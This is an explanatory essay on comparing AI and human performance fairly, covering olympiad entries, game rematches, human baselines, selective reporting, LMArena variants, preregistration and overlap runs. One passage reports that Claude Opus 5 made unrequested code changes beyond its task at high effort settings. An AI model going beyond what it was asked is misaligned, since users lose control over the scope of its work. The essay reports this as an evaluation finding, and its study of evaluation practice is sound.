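The number of AI entrants in 2025 is unknown. The IMO said companies had "privately tested" their models on the problems (AFP, 2025). A student who scores zero on a problem still appears on the public scoreboard, as the coordinator in *A brief perspective* pointed out, but a company whose model did badly could choose not to report the result.

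### The 2026 olympiad: perfect scores under unpublished rules

In July 2026, when the contest took place in Shanghai, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the social media company known in English as RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 students did as well. The year before, five students had scored 42 and no AI system had.

This time the IMO ran a process for AI entries. Most of what is public about it comes from RedNote's statement, reported in GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The organisers released the problems to companies only after the students had sat the exam. The companies had to submit solutions by a deadline, without human intervention during the test, and the organisers marked the solutions. The Chinese news site 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) reports that Huawei took part at the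 IMO's invitation and quotes Dolinar's message congratulating the company on its 42 points.

The written rules do not appear to be public. None of the posts on IMO's *News* (2026) page between May 16 and July 24, 2026, set out rules for AI entrants or announced AI results. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether the deadline was four and a half hours or several days, how many runs an entrant could make, which tools it could use, or how the organisers enforced the ban on human help. Companies normally run such systems on their own computers. If they did so here, the ban depended on trust, as it did in the February round of First Proof.

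The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest for school students, shows that an olympiad can publish such rules in advance. For its 2026 contest in August, IOAI (2026) opened registration for AI models from June 1 to July 15, which lets the organisers know who entered before any results are known. It released the tasks to registered organisations as the students' rounds began and gave each model a six-hour window for submissions on each of two days. IOAI's *Rules & Format* also covers scoring, ranking and the publication of results. It allows late corrections only if they don't substantially alter the format.

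The two perfect scores came from systems built for the task. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's entry as a contest-optimised agent that could use software for symbolic algebra and geometric drawing. RedNote's laboratory ran a variant of its model in an internal harness that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them.

| Entry | Time | Tools and preparation | Marked by | Score |
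|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.5 hours on each of two days | Pen and paper | IMO coordinators, with team leaders | Up to 42 |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Up to three days for a problem | Experts translated the problems and proofs | Two outside mathematicians | 28 |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | Same as students | No tools or internet | Three former medallists | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Within the students' limit | Collection of solutions, general hints | IMO coordinators | 35 |
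| Huawei's agent, 2026 | Deadline of unknown length | Algebra and geometry software | IMO organisers | 42 |
| RedNote's system, 2026 | Deadline of unknown length | Custom harness with tools for checking proofs | IMO organisers | 42 |

The rise from 35 to 42 can't be attributed to better models alone. OpenAI's 2025 model worked without tools, while both 2026 systems had them. The problems were also new, and the time limit may have been longer. The perfect scores don't show that the two systems equalled the seven best students on the same exam, because an algebra program would make the exam much easier for a student too.

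RedNote claimed the first perfect score by a large language model under official judging, while Huawei's publicity described its entry as the first *agent* to achieve one. The claims could both be true because they use slightly different categories.

Reports soon misattributed RedNote's score. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited it to dots-note-3.0 and said the company planned to release that model. In August, RedNote's laboratory released dots3-note Preview. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) explains that a branch of this model scored the 42 points inside the custom harness. The release includes neither the branch nor the harness, so people who download it have no reason to expect the same score.

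Other people ran models on the 2026 problems informally. The investor Deedy Das gave them to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and announced that all four had scored 42. The press report of these runs gives no time limit, prompts or marking method. Cline, which makes a programming assistant, tested a range of cheaper models, and DeepSeek's reached a gold-medal score for about 12 cents. However, Cline finalized its harness after seeing the first results and used AI models to mark the proofs.

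Das's conclusion that leading AI had moved well beyond olympiad level is very likely correct, since public models had solved several research problems in First Proof's June round, which used expert referees. But his runs add little evidence for it. Official and informal scores should not appear in the same ranking, even when both are 42.

### Rematches in chess, StarCraft and Dota

Disputes of this kind are older than language models. Three well-known game contests from 2017 to 2019 each depended on a rule that critics considered unfair or artificial. After two of them, DeepMind played again under stricter rules. The system in the third was never tested on the full game.

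In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the leading program Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins and 72 draws. Both programs had one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that Stockfish normally varies the time it spends on each move. He also said it had too little memory for storing the positions it had already analysed.

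DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science* reported a 1,000-game match under more conventional conditions. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish had 32 times as much memory for positions as in the first match, and it also had tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. With draws counted as half a point, its share of the points fell from 64% to 57%. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, its lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50. AlphaZero was still stronger, but the first match had made it look further ahead and unbeatable. The two programs ran on different kinds of chips in both matches, so even the second result doesn't show which would win with equal computing.

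In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its system AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa, two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, by five games to none each. AlphaStar could take in every visible part of the map at once, while a human player has to keep moving a virtual camera to see one part at a time. It took fewer actions per minute than the professionals on average, but critics noticed short bursts of precise commands that no human could match.

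MaNa then won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera. That version had trained for only about a week, so it may have lost because of the camera, the short training or MaNa's experience of the earlier games. DeepMind ran a better test later in 2019. With TLO's advice, it gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar then played anonymously against people on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of them. This supports a claim that AlphaStar was a very strong player under roughly human limits, but not that it would have beaten two leading professionals ten times in a row under them.

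In April 2019, OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. In Dota 2, two teams of five players choose characters, called heroes, with different abilities. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes, although the full game had 117 at the time. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. The restriction put OG at a greater disadvantage because its players couldn't use what they knew about the other 100 heroes, most of which OpenAI Five had never trained with.

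OpenAI let the public play against the same system for a few days, and it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. The hero pool was still restricted, so these games showed only that the victory over OG had not been a fluke. The most useful evidence about the full game came from OpenAI's own training, in which the system played better than about 95% of human players with pools of up to 25 heroes. But it was improving too slowly to reach professional strength before the match. There was no rematch with all the heroes. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, and a headline that omits the restriction misreports the result.

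### Language models playing Pokémon

In 2025, people began to compare language models by how far they got in the early Pokémon games, in which the player trains creatures and collects eight badges before a final contest. Anthropic announced in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned three badges in *Pokémon Red*. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the almost identical *Pokémon Blue*, and many spectators concluded that Gemini was far ahead.

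The two models had different harnesses. Claude worked mostly from screenshots, with notes and a tool for moving around. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, built Gemini's harness, which extracted information from the game's memory and provided a text map of the places Gemini had explored. Gemini could also use specialised helpers to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Zhang warned viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark or compare the two models directly.

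He had also changed the harness during the first run, which took about 813 hours. A second run, with the same model and the changed harness, took about half as long. People usually finish the game in a few dozen hours, working from the screen alone. "Gemini completed Pokémon" is true of both runs, but the completion times also depended on the harness and, in the first run, on an engineer improving it during play.

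OpenAI's models provided a cleaner comparison because another independent developer ran o3 and later GPT-5 on *Pokémon Red* in largely the same harness. o3 needed about 18,000 steps to finish, and GPT-5 needed about 6,500. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 was better at the game, although one run of each is too few to tell by how much.

### Choosing the people

A claim that AI beats people also depends on which people took the test. In Cline's runs on the 2026 olympiad, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 21 points. That was above the median student's 16, but well below the 29 required for gold and half what the best students scored. Even the median student had earned a place among a country's six best young mathematicians, so calling that student "the median human" would be very misleading.

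To compare AI systems with ordinary people, ARC Prize had roughly 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games, which they had never seen, without instructions. When the benchmark came out, ARC Prize gave human performance as 100%, meaning that people had been able to complete every game, not that each person had completed all of them efficiently. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%.

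The 100% resembles a best-of-n score for people, since humans get credit for a game if some testers completed it. By the same rule, an AI system would get credit for a game if any of its runs succeeded. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, ten points below the average tester and 62 points below the 100% for "humans". A reader who sees only the second gap will think the model was much further behind an ordinary player than it was.

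ARC-AGI-3's scoring squares the ratio of a human baseline's action count to the system's, so the score also depends on how the testers' results are summarised. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 44, 50, 60, 80 and 100 actions. The median is 42, so a system that also takes 42 actions scores 100% against the median. It scores (25/42)², or 35%, against the second-best player, who took 25.

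The median depends on how evaluators count people who give up. If the four slowest players in this example had quit and been left out, the median of the remaining six would be 32.5 actions, and the system's score would drop to 60% even though the people had done worse as a group. Evaluators can avoid this by counting anyone who quits as slower than everyone who finished, which keeps the median at 42.

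### Practice, pay and time

Practice can change a human baseline by a larger factor than most changes of harness. Kwa and colleagues, whose paper introduced METR's time horizon, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who regularly maintained the code. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours. If an AI system makes that repair, evaluators could count it as a 20-minute task or as one of up to six hours, depending on whose time they measured.

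Both figures are valid. The contractor's time is useful to a company deciding whether to hire temporary help, and the maintainer's time to a team that already knows its code. METR usually uses people who don't know the project, and they are also closer to the position of an AI system seeing the code for the first time.

Pay affects how hard people try and what they try to do. Someone paid a flat fee for an hour has little reason to persist with a frustrating puzzle. A bonus for each completed puzzle gives them a reason to continue, and a bonus for speed may lead them to guess. On ARC-AGI-3, a player who doesn't know that actions are counted will press keys freely to see what happens, while one who is paid to use few actions will stop and think first. Evaluators should give people the same goal as the system and publish the payment terms with the instructions.

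The time and tools people are given matter most when the tasks are hard. In 2025, Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet.

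OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22% of the problems, slightly more than the average team's 19% or so. But the eight teams together solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. By that standard the people were clearly ahead. The combined figure is again a kind of best-of-eight score, so a fair comparison would give the model eight attempts, though eight teams with different expertise probably vary more than eight runs of one model.

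The time limit favoured the model too. Four and a half hours for 23 problems is less than 12 minutes each, and a specialist might spend a day on one of them. A team could divide the problems among its members, but then most people would be working outside their own field. Later models have far surpassed o4-mini, so the result no longer shows what current AI can do, but it is still a good example of a verdict that reversed when the evaluators changed how they counted the humans' answers.

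### Physicians with and without reference materials

Microsoft has tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO against physicians under two sets of conditions. The system coordinates language models to ask questions about a simulated patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive.

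In a 2025 Microsoft study, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain worked through such cases without search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They diagnosed about 20% correctly, while MAI-DxO reached up to 85.5%. Microsoft announced that its system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Physicians in a hospital can look things up, so the comparison excluded a normal part of their job.

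The physicians in Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, had reference materials. They diagnosed 36% of the hard journal cases correctly, and the system diagnosed 83%. The system was still 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians, down from more than four times in the earlier study. The reference materials may not explain all of the physicians' increase from 20% to 36%, because the two studies may also have differed in their physicians and cases.

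The choice of patients also mattered. On more typical emergency cases in the 2026 study, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, a ratio of 1.7. A hospital manager would learn more from this comparison than from the journal cases, because few of the hospital's patients have illnesses that a leading journal would publish.

All the physicians in the 2026 study were generalists. The journal's cases cover many specialities, so a kidney specialist would probably do better than a generalist on the kidney cases and no better on the rest. A hospital would send each patient to the right specialist, and physicians there can consult one another, examine the patient in person and see how an illness develops. The results support the claim that MAI-DxO diagnosed these simulated cases more accurately than generalists with reference materials. To claim that it outperforms a hospital, Microsoft would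 have to test it against specialists who could confer, on patients not selected for difficulty.

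## Fixing the scoring and the choice of runs beforehand

Microsoft published its diagnostic system's lead over physicians on both the hard journal cases and the more typical emergency cases. If it had announced only the larger lead, its numbers would still have been true, but readers would have overestimated the system's advantage.

Developers may have more results than they report because they tested several versions of a model, ran each one several times, tried different settings or marked the same answers in more than one way. Choosing which results to report after seeing them is *selective reporting*, and it can mislead readers even if nobody has altered a score.

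### The arithmetic of the best run

If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, its scores will average 50% over many runs, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. About two-thirds of the scores will be between 47.8% and 52.2%.

A developer who makes ten runs and reports only the best will report about 53.4% on average. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.4 points here. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra runs. Reporting the best of two adds 1.3 points on average, and reporting the best of 100 adds only 5.6.

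For a model that averages 50%, choosing the best of ten runs raises the score most when every question is a coin flip. If the model always solves the same 250 questions and never solves the others, all ten runs score exactly 50% and choosing among them gains nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

Choosing among versions of a model is different, because one version may actually be better. Suppose ten versions differ in true ability, also with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the developer tests each one once. The top scorer will beat the average by about 4.9 points, but only half of that lead will come from greater ability. The developer is right to release that version, but should test it again and report the new score, which doesn't include the luck that raised the first one.

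The choice of benchmark can mislead in the same way. If two equally good models take 20 unrelated tests, there is about a 40% chance that the first will have a "statistically significant" win over the second on at least one of them. The choice of settings can also mislead. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic normally reports results at maximum reasoning effort, but on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult computer tasks, it reports 44.4% from the next level down. Maximum effort gave 43%, a difference the card describes as within noise. The choice hardly affects the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.5% at its own best setting, but it could change which model comes out ahead when scores are closer.

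A developer can also change the test setup for its own model. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, writes that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes could perhaps be justified, but that they made comparison with other systems on the leaderboard meaningless.

### What error bars repair

For one run of the 500 coin flips, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. Readers who see it will know not to make much of a two-point lead. But this margin is valid only for a run that wasn't chosen for its score. The same interval around the best of ten runs contains the true score only 78% of the time, because it misses whenever any of the ten lands more than 4.4 points above the true score (0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). For the best of 27 runs, it contains the true score about 50% of the time.

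The same ten runs can make a score more accurate if the developer reports their average, which reduces the score's standard deviation from 2.2 points to 0.7.

Epoch AI, for example, runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. It reports the average with an error bar of one standard error either side, a range that should contain the true score about two times in three. For a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, it measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap on the same questions. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, such as the prompt, which error bars don't cover. It couldn't identify which settings differed, because developers often don't report them.

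### Private variants on LMArena

The best-known dispute over selective reporting concerns LMArena, a website whose leaderboard was long called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that companies could test unreleased variants under false names and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none. As the paper discloses, several of the researchers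 worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit noise if it is free to discard the lower score. The margins of error in the experiment were about 21 points. With that much noise, reporting the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points to the score on average, and reporting the best of 27 would add about 22.

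The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants, and their paper gives two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied, correctly, that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27.

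LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce this, since the random error with 3,000 votes is only about 6 points. LMArena added that the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in after release. If the old votes still count, though, about half of it would remain after another 3,000 votes, and the press usually reports a model's rank in the first few days.

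If the variants really differ, much of the gain from testing them comes from voters' preference for the winner rather than from luck. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for. But a company that uses LMArena's voters to pick from 27 variants has tuned its choice to LMArena in a way that a rival submitting one model has not. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

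"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company could still pick the best of ten without any warning on its score. LMArena could remove the effect of lucky early votes more simply by having each company name its chosen variant and counting only the votes cast after that.

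### OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems

Readers can infer little about a success rate from a list of successes without the *denominator*, the number of problems attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" without a denominator. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The mathematicians in that independent group (AGMAI) then asked colleagues how AI companies should release such results, and their *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies.

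OpenAI's October 6 release did state how many problems the company had given its model, roughly 4,000. The table combines this denominator with the percentages that Leech and colleagues give for the 372 results.

| Kind of result | Share of the 372 | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result OpenAI released | 100% | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution, according to OpenAI | 63% | About 234 | 6% |
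| Complete proof checked in Lean | 42% | About 156 | 4% |
| Published prompt and reasoning summary | 3% | 10 | 0.25% |

Saying that the model solved 9% of the problems would be an overstatement, because another 27% of the 372 results cover only special cases. OpenAI's count supports a figure of about 6%.

For the proofs checked in Lean, someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original problem, since a valid proof of a slightly easier statement would leave the problem open. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this for the whole collection. They saw little room for a mismatch in one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Some of the Lean proofs may also cover only special cases, so the 4% isn't the share of problems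 fully solved.

The other 58% are not necessarily wrong. OpenAI was still adding Lean versions, and some areas of mathematics are harder to formalise than others. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

OpenAI's 6% success rate applies only to the 4,000 problems on its list. Leech and colleagues recall that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The rate may have fallen because the longer list contains harder problems, rather than because the model became worse. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, nobody can use the 6% to predict how the model would do on a mathematician's next problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that is meant to help with this. Its organisers choose the problems and grade their importance with the help of mathematicians,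 so the denominator stays the same across AI systems.

Cost figures should also account for failed attempts. OpenAI stated that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. That average covers only the successful attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times that amount for each result it released, or about $1,100 to $11,000.

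OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, which limits what readers can conclude about human help. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Readers can check the ten prompts for mathematical hints, but for the other 362 results they have to rely on that statement. It also allows for exceptions, such as the zeta function result, which OpenAI didn't obtain by its standard procedure.

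An unreleased OpenAI model produced computer-checked results on about 4% of roughly 4,000 open problems and, by the company's count, fully solved about 6%. These results don't show that the model solves 6% of open problems in general, or that it found every solution without a mathematician's guidance.

### Anthropic's olympiad test

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how to avoid selecting the best run. The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, working at maximum effort without tools or a harness, with a limit of 256,000 tokens per solution. Three AI models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Anthropic's own) marked each solution. A solution counted as correct only if all three agreed, and they accepted all 24.

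Human experts then marked one solution per problem. According to the system card, Anthropic had specified beforehand that they would mark the first one in the packet. The experts gave all six solutions full marks, for a total of 42 out of 42.

This rule would have mattered more if the model had been less reliable. If each solution had a 60% chance of being correct, the first solutions would have been right on 3.6 problems on average. Picking the best of the four for each problem would have raised that average to 5.8, a pass@4 result that could easily have appeared in a headline as an ordinary score. By reporting all 24 verdicts, Anthropic also showed that the perfect score didn't depend on a lucky first attempt. For any one problem, though, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%.

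One minor weakness in the protocol is that Anthropic had the model try again at lower effort if a solution reached the token limit, which happened once. The retry didn't depend on whether the answer was right, so it is much less suspect than replacing a wrong proof. But under a strict limit the attempt would have failed, leaving 23 successes out of 24. The card doesn't state whether the replacement was among the six solutions that people marked. If it was, the strict score would have been 35, still above the 29 needed for gold.

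These marks were unofficial, and the AI markers used a marking scheme that another model wrote and Anthropic checked against public solutions. Anthropic described the procedure only when it published the results, eight days after the contest, so readers have to trust that the company chose the first solutions in advance.

### What to register

If Anthropic had posted the same procedure publicly before July 15, readers could have checked the order of events themselves, which is the purpose of preregistration. A useful plan can fit on one page if it settles the choices that could later affect the result. The table shows a plan for a hypothetical comparison of two programming systems.

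| Item | Registered rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | One named version of each, with default settings | Reporting the best of several versions |
| Tasks | All 200 bugs on a dated list | Dropping kinds of bug that one system handles badly |
| Success | The fix passes the hidden tests; refusals and timeouts count as failures | Switching to more lenient marking |
| Exclusions | A bug is removed for both systems if the official fix fails the tests | Removing bugs because a system failed them |
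| Number of runs | Five per bug, all counted | Reporting the best run |
| Stopping | After the fifth run, whatever the scores | Continuing until the preferred system leads |
| Main result | Difference in average success rate, with a 95% interval | Choosing the most flattering measure |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose the two systems are equally good, and the evaluators check for a significant difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the benchmark. If they stop as soon as they find one, they will declare a winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Evaluators who want to save money by stopping early can use a stricter threshold at each check, but they have to set it before they start.

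The success rule has to cover answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, including blank ones, which First Proof scored higher than wrong proofs in October. It also has to cover answers in the wrong format. Epoch AI gives these no points on GPQA-Diamond, and under this rule Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. The strict rule is defensible for testing a product that has to follow instructions, but a researcher who wants to measure scientific knowledge should register a more lenient one.

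### Tasks that turn out to be broken

Even careful evaluators find faulty tasks after a test has begun. Although they can't list these tasks in advance, they can specify in the plan how they will identify and handle them.

The safest criterion for excluding tasks doesn't use the tested systems' results. ProgramBench, for example, asks a system to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. Before calculating Opus 5's score, Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. A test that the original can't pass is clearly unreliable, and the exclusion doesn't depend on how well Opus 5 did. Someone could still choose the 0.9 threshold after seeing which value gives the most favorable result, so the plan should specify the threshold.

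Correcting an answer key is riskier, because evaluators usually find errors by looking at answers that were marked wrong, and this can bias the score upwards. Anthropic reports that it found and corrected minor errors in the reference answers and marking of RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, and marked all the results by the corrected version. Applying the corrections to every model is right, but the bias can remain.

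Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100, but the answer key contains ten errors. Five of the model's correct answers were marked wrong and five of its wrong answers were marked right, so its true score is also 60. If the evaluators review only the failures, they will find the first five errors and raise the score to 65. To avoid this, they can have someone who doesn't know the models' results check the whole key, or a random sample of it if the benchmark is large. They should also publish the score under both the original and the corrected key.

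Corrections to the description of a test also matter. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic noted that it had described a change to the scoring of the BenchCAD benchmark that it hadn't yet made when it produced the published scores. Readers comparing those scores with later ones can therefore tell which scoring rule applied.

### Exploratory results

Many developers would object that their work moves too fast for a plan fixed in advance. Evaluators may have only a few days to test a new model before its release, and they may not know what it can do until they have tried it. If they followed a fixed plan, they might spend those days measuring the wrong thing.

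The objection is right about exploration. Anthropic noticed that Opus 5's scores on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, fell when the model ran at effort settings above "high". The model had been making unrequested improvements to the code, which the scoring penalised. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered the score on most of the affected tasks. Nobody would have predicted this when planning the runs, and it is useful to anyone who wants to program with the model.

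Evaluators can report a useful discovery separately from the official score. Anthropic reported the FrontierCode results without the extra instruction and described its effect separately. Other evaluators can label each result as registered or *exploratory*, and say how many versions, prompts and settings they tried before finding it. They can then register the new prompt and test it on fresh tasks or on the next model. An exploratory result can still be correct, but the label lets readers know that the score may include some luck.

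The pace of releases doesn't prevent registration either, since a plan can predate the model it covers. Researchers registered a protocol in March 2026 and later applied it to six models that didn't exist when they wrote it. A company that tests dozens of models a year could use one standing plan for all of them and record any changes to it before the next test.

A developer could still defeat the purpose of registering a plan by running the test privately first and registering only a plan that it knows will succeed. This is hard to rule out on a public benchmark. A developer can't do it if the tasks don't exist yet, as with next year's olympiad problems, and would find it much harder if an outside evaluator kept the tasks secret until the developer had named its model and settings.

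## Comparing scores when rules or tasks change

A standing plan works only while its rules suit the models. Companies add features that an old harness can't use, test questions end up in training data, and the best models score so close to 100% that a benchmark no longer separates them. If evaluators keep the rules fixed, the scores mean less each year, but if they change the rules, readers can't tell how much of a higher score comes from better models.

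SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from Scale AI, shows how easily looser test conditions can be mistaken for better models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks in eight months. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at launch. According to the notes published with the benchmark's code, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, those first runs had a limit of $2 and 50 turns per task. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, later listed the same model at 41.8%, with 250 turns and no cost limit, though the reasoning effort may have differed too. About 18 of the 57 points, or a third of the rise, could therefore have come from looser conditions.

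### Overlap runs

Evaluators can measure the effect of a rule change with *overlap runs*, in which they test an old and a new model under both the old and new rules. Suppose they get these scores:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 60 | 70 |

Without the overlap runs, readers would see only a rise from 40 to 70. How those 30 points are divided between the rules and the model depends on which change is counted first. If the rules change first, the old model goes from 40 to 55, so the rules account for 15 points and the better model for the other 15. If the model changes first, it accounts for 20 points (40 to 60) and the rules for 10 (60 to 70).

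Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new rules add 15 points to the old model's score but 10 to the new model's, which statisticians call an *interaction*. If the rules had added 15 points to both, the new model would have scored 75 and the order wouldn't matter. Some analysts average the two orders, attributing 12.5 points to the rules and 17.5 to the model. That average is a convention, so evaluators should publish all four scores to let readers choose the comparison they need. Someone choosing between the models today, for example, would compare 55 with 70.

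Small interactions are hard to measure. With 500 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the effect of the rules on one model and about 8 points for the interaction, which is the difference between two such effects. The 15-point gain is clearly real, but the 5-point interaction could be due to chance. Using the same tasks in all four runs usually narrows these margins.

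A change of harness can affect some models much more than others. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, first in a harness that offered only a command line and then in OpenAI's Codex. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the full model's score rose from 50.5% to 54.7%, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7% and the nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1%. If the evaluators had run only the full model in both harnesses, they would have estimated the harness effect at about 4 points, which is more than 10 points too low for the nano version. It is safer to use at least three models that range from weak to strong.

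### METR's new task suite

METR revised its time-horizon measurements in January 2026 and published unusually detailed overlap results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes two changes. The task set grew from 170 to 228, with 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 edited, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running them, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

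METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table gives five of them, with 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimates for the oldest models and raised those for recent ones, so progress looks faster. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by a factor of 34 in the old version and 89 in the new one. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two trends also use slightly different sets of models.

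METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems because, as METR points out, the intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two sets overlap heavily. About 102 of the original 170 tasks were unchanged. A trend calculated from those tasks alone would help show how much of the faster growth comes from the additions and edits.

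METR also ran some models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software. The four time horizons for o3, in minutes, form another two-by-two table.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The total change is 25 minutes. Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and then changing the software adds 3. Changing the software first removes 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. Some of this is random noise, but o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria on the old tasks. Across all the models it compared, METR found no consistent advantage for either kind of software and attributed most of the revision to the tasks and to chance.

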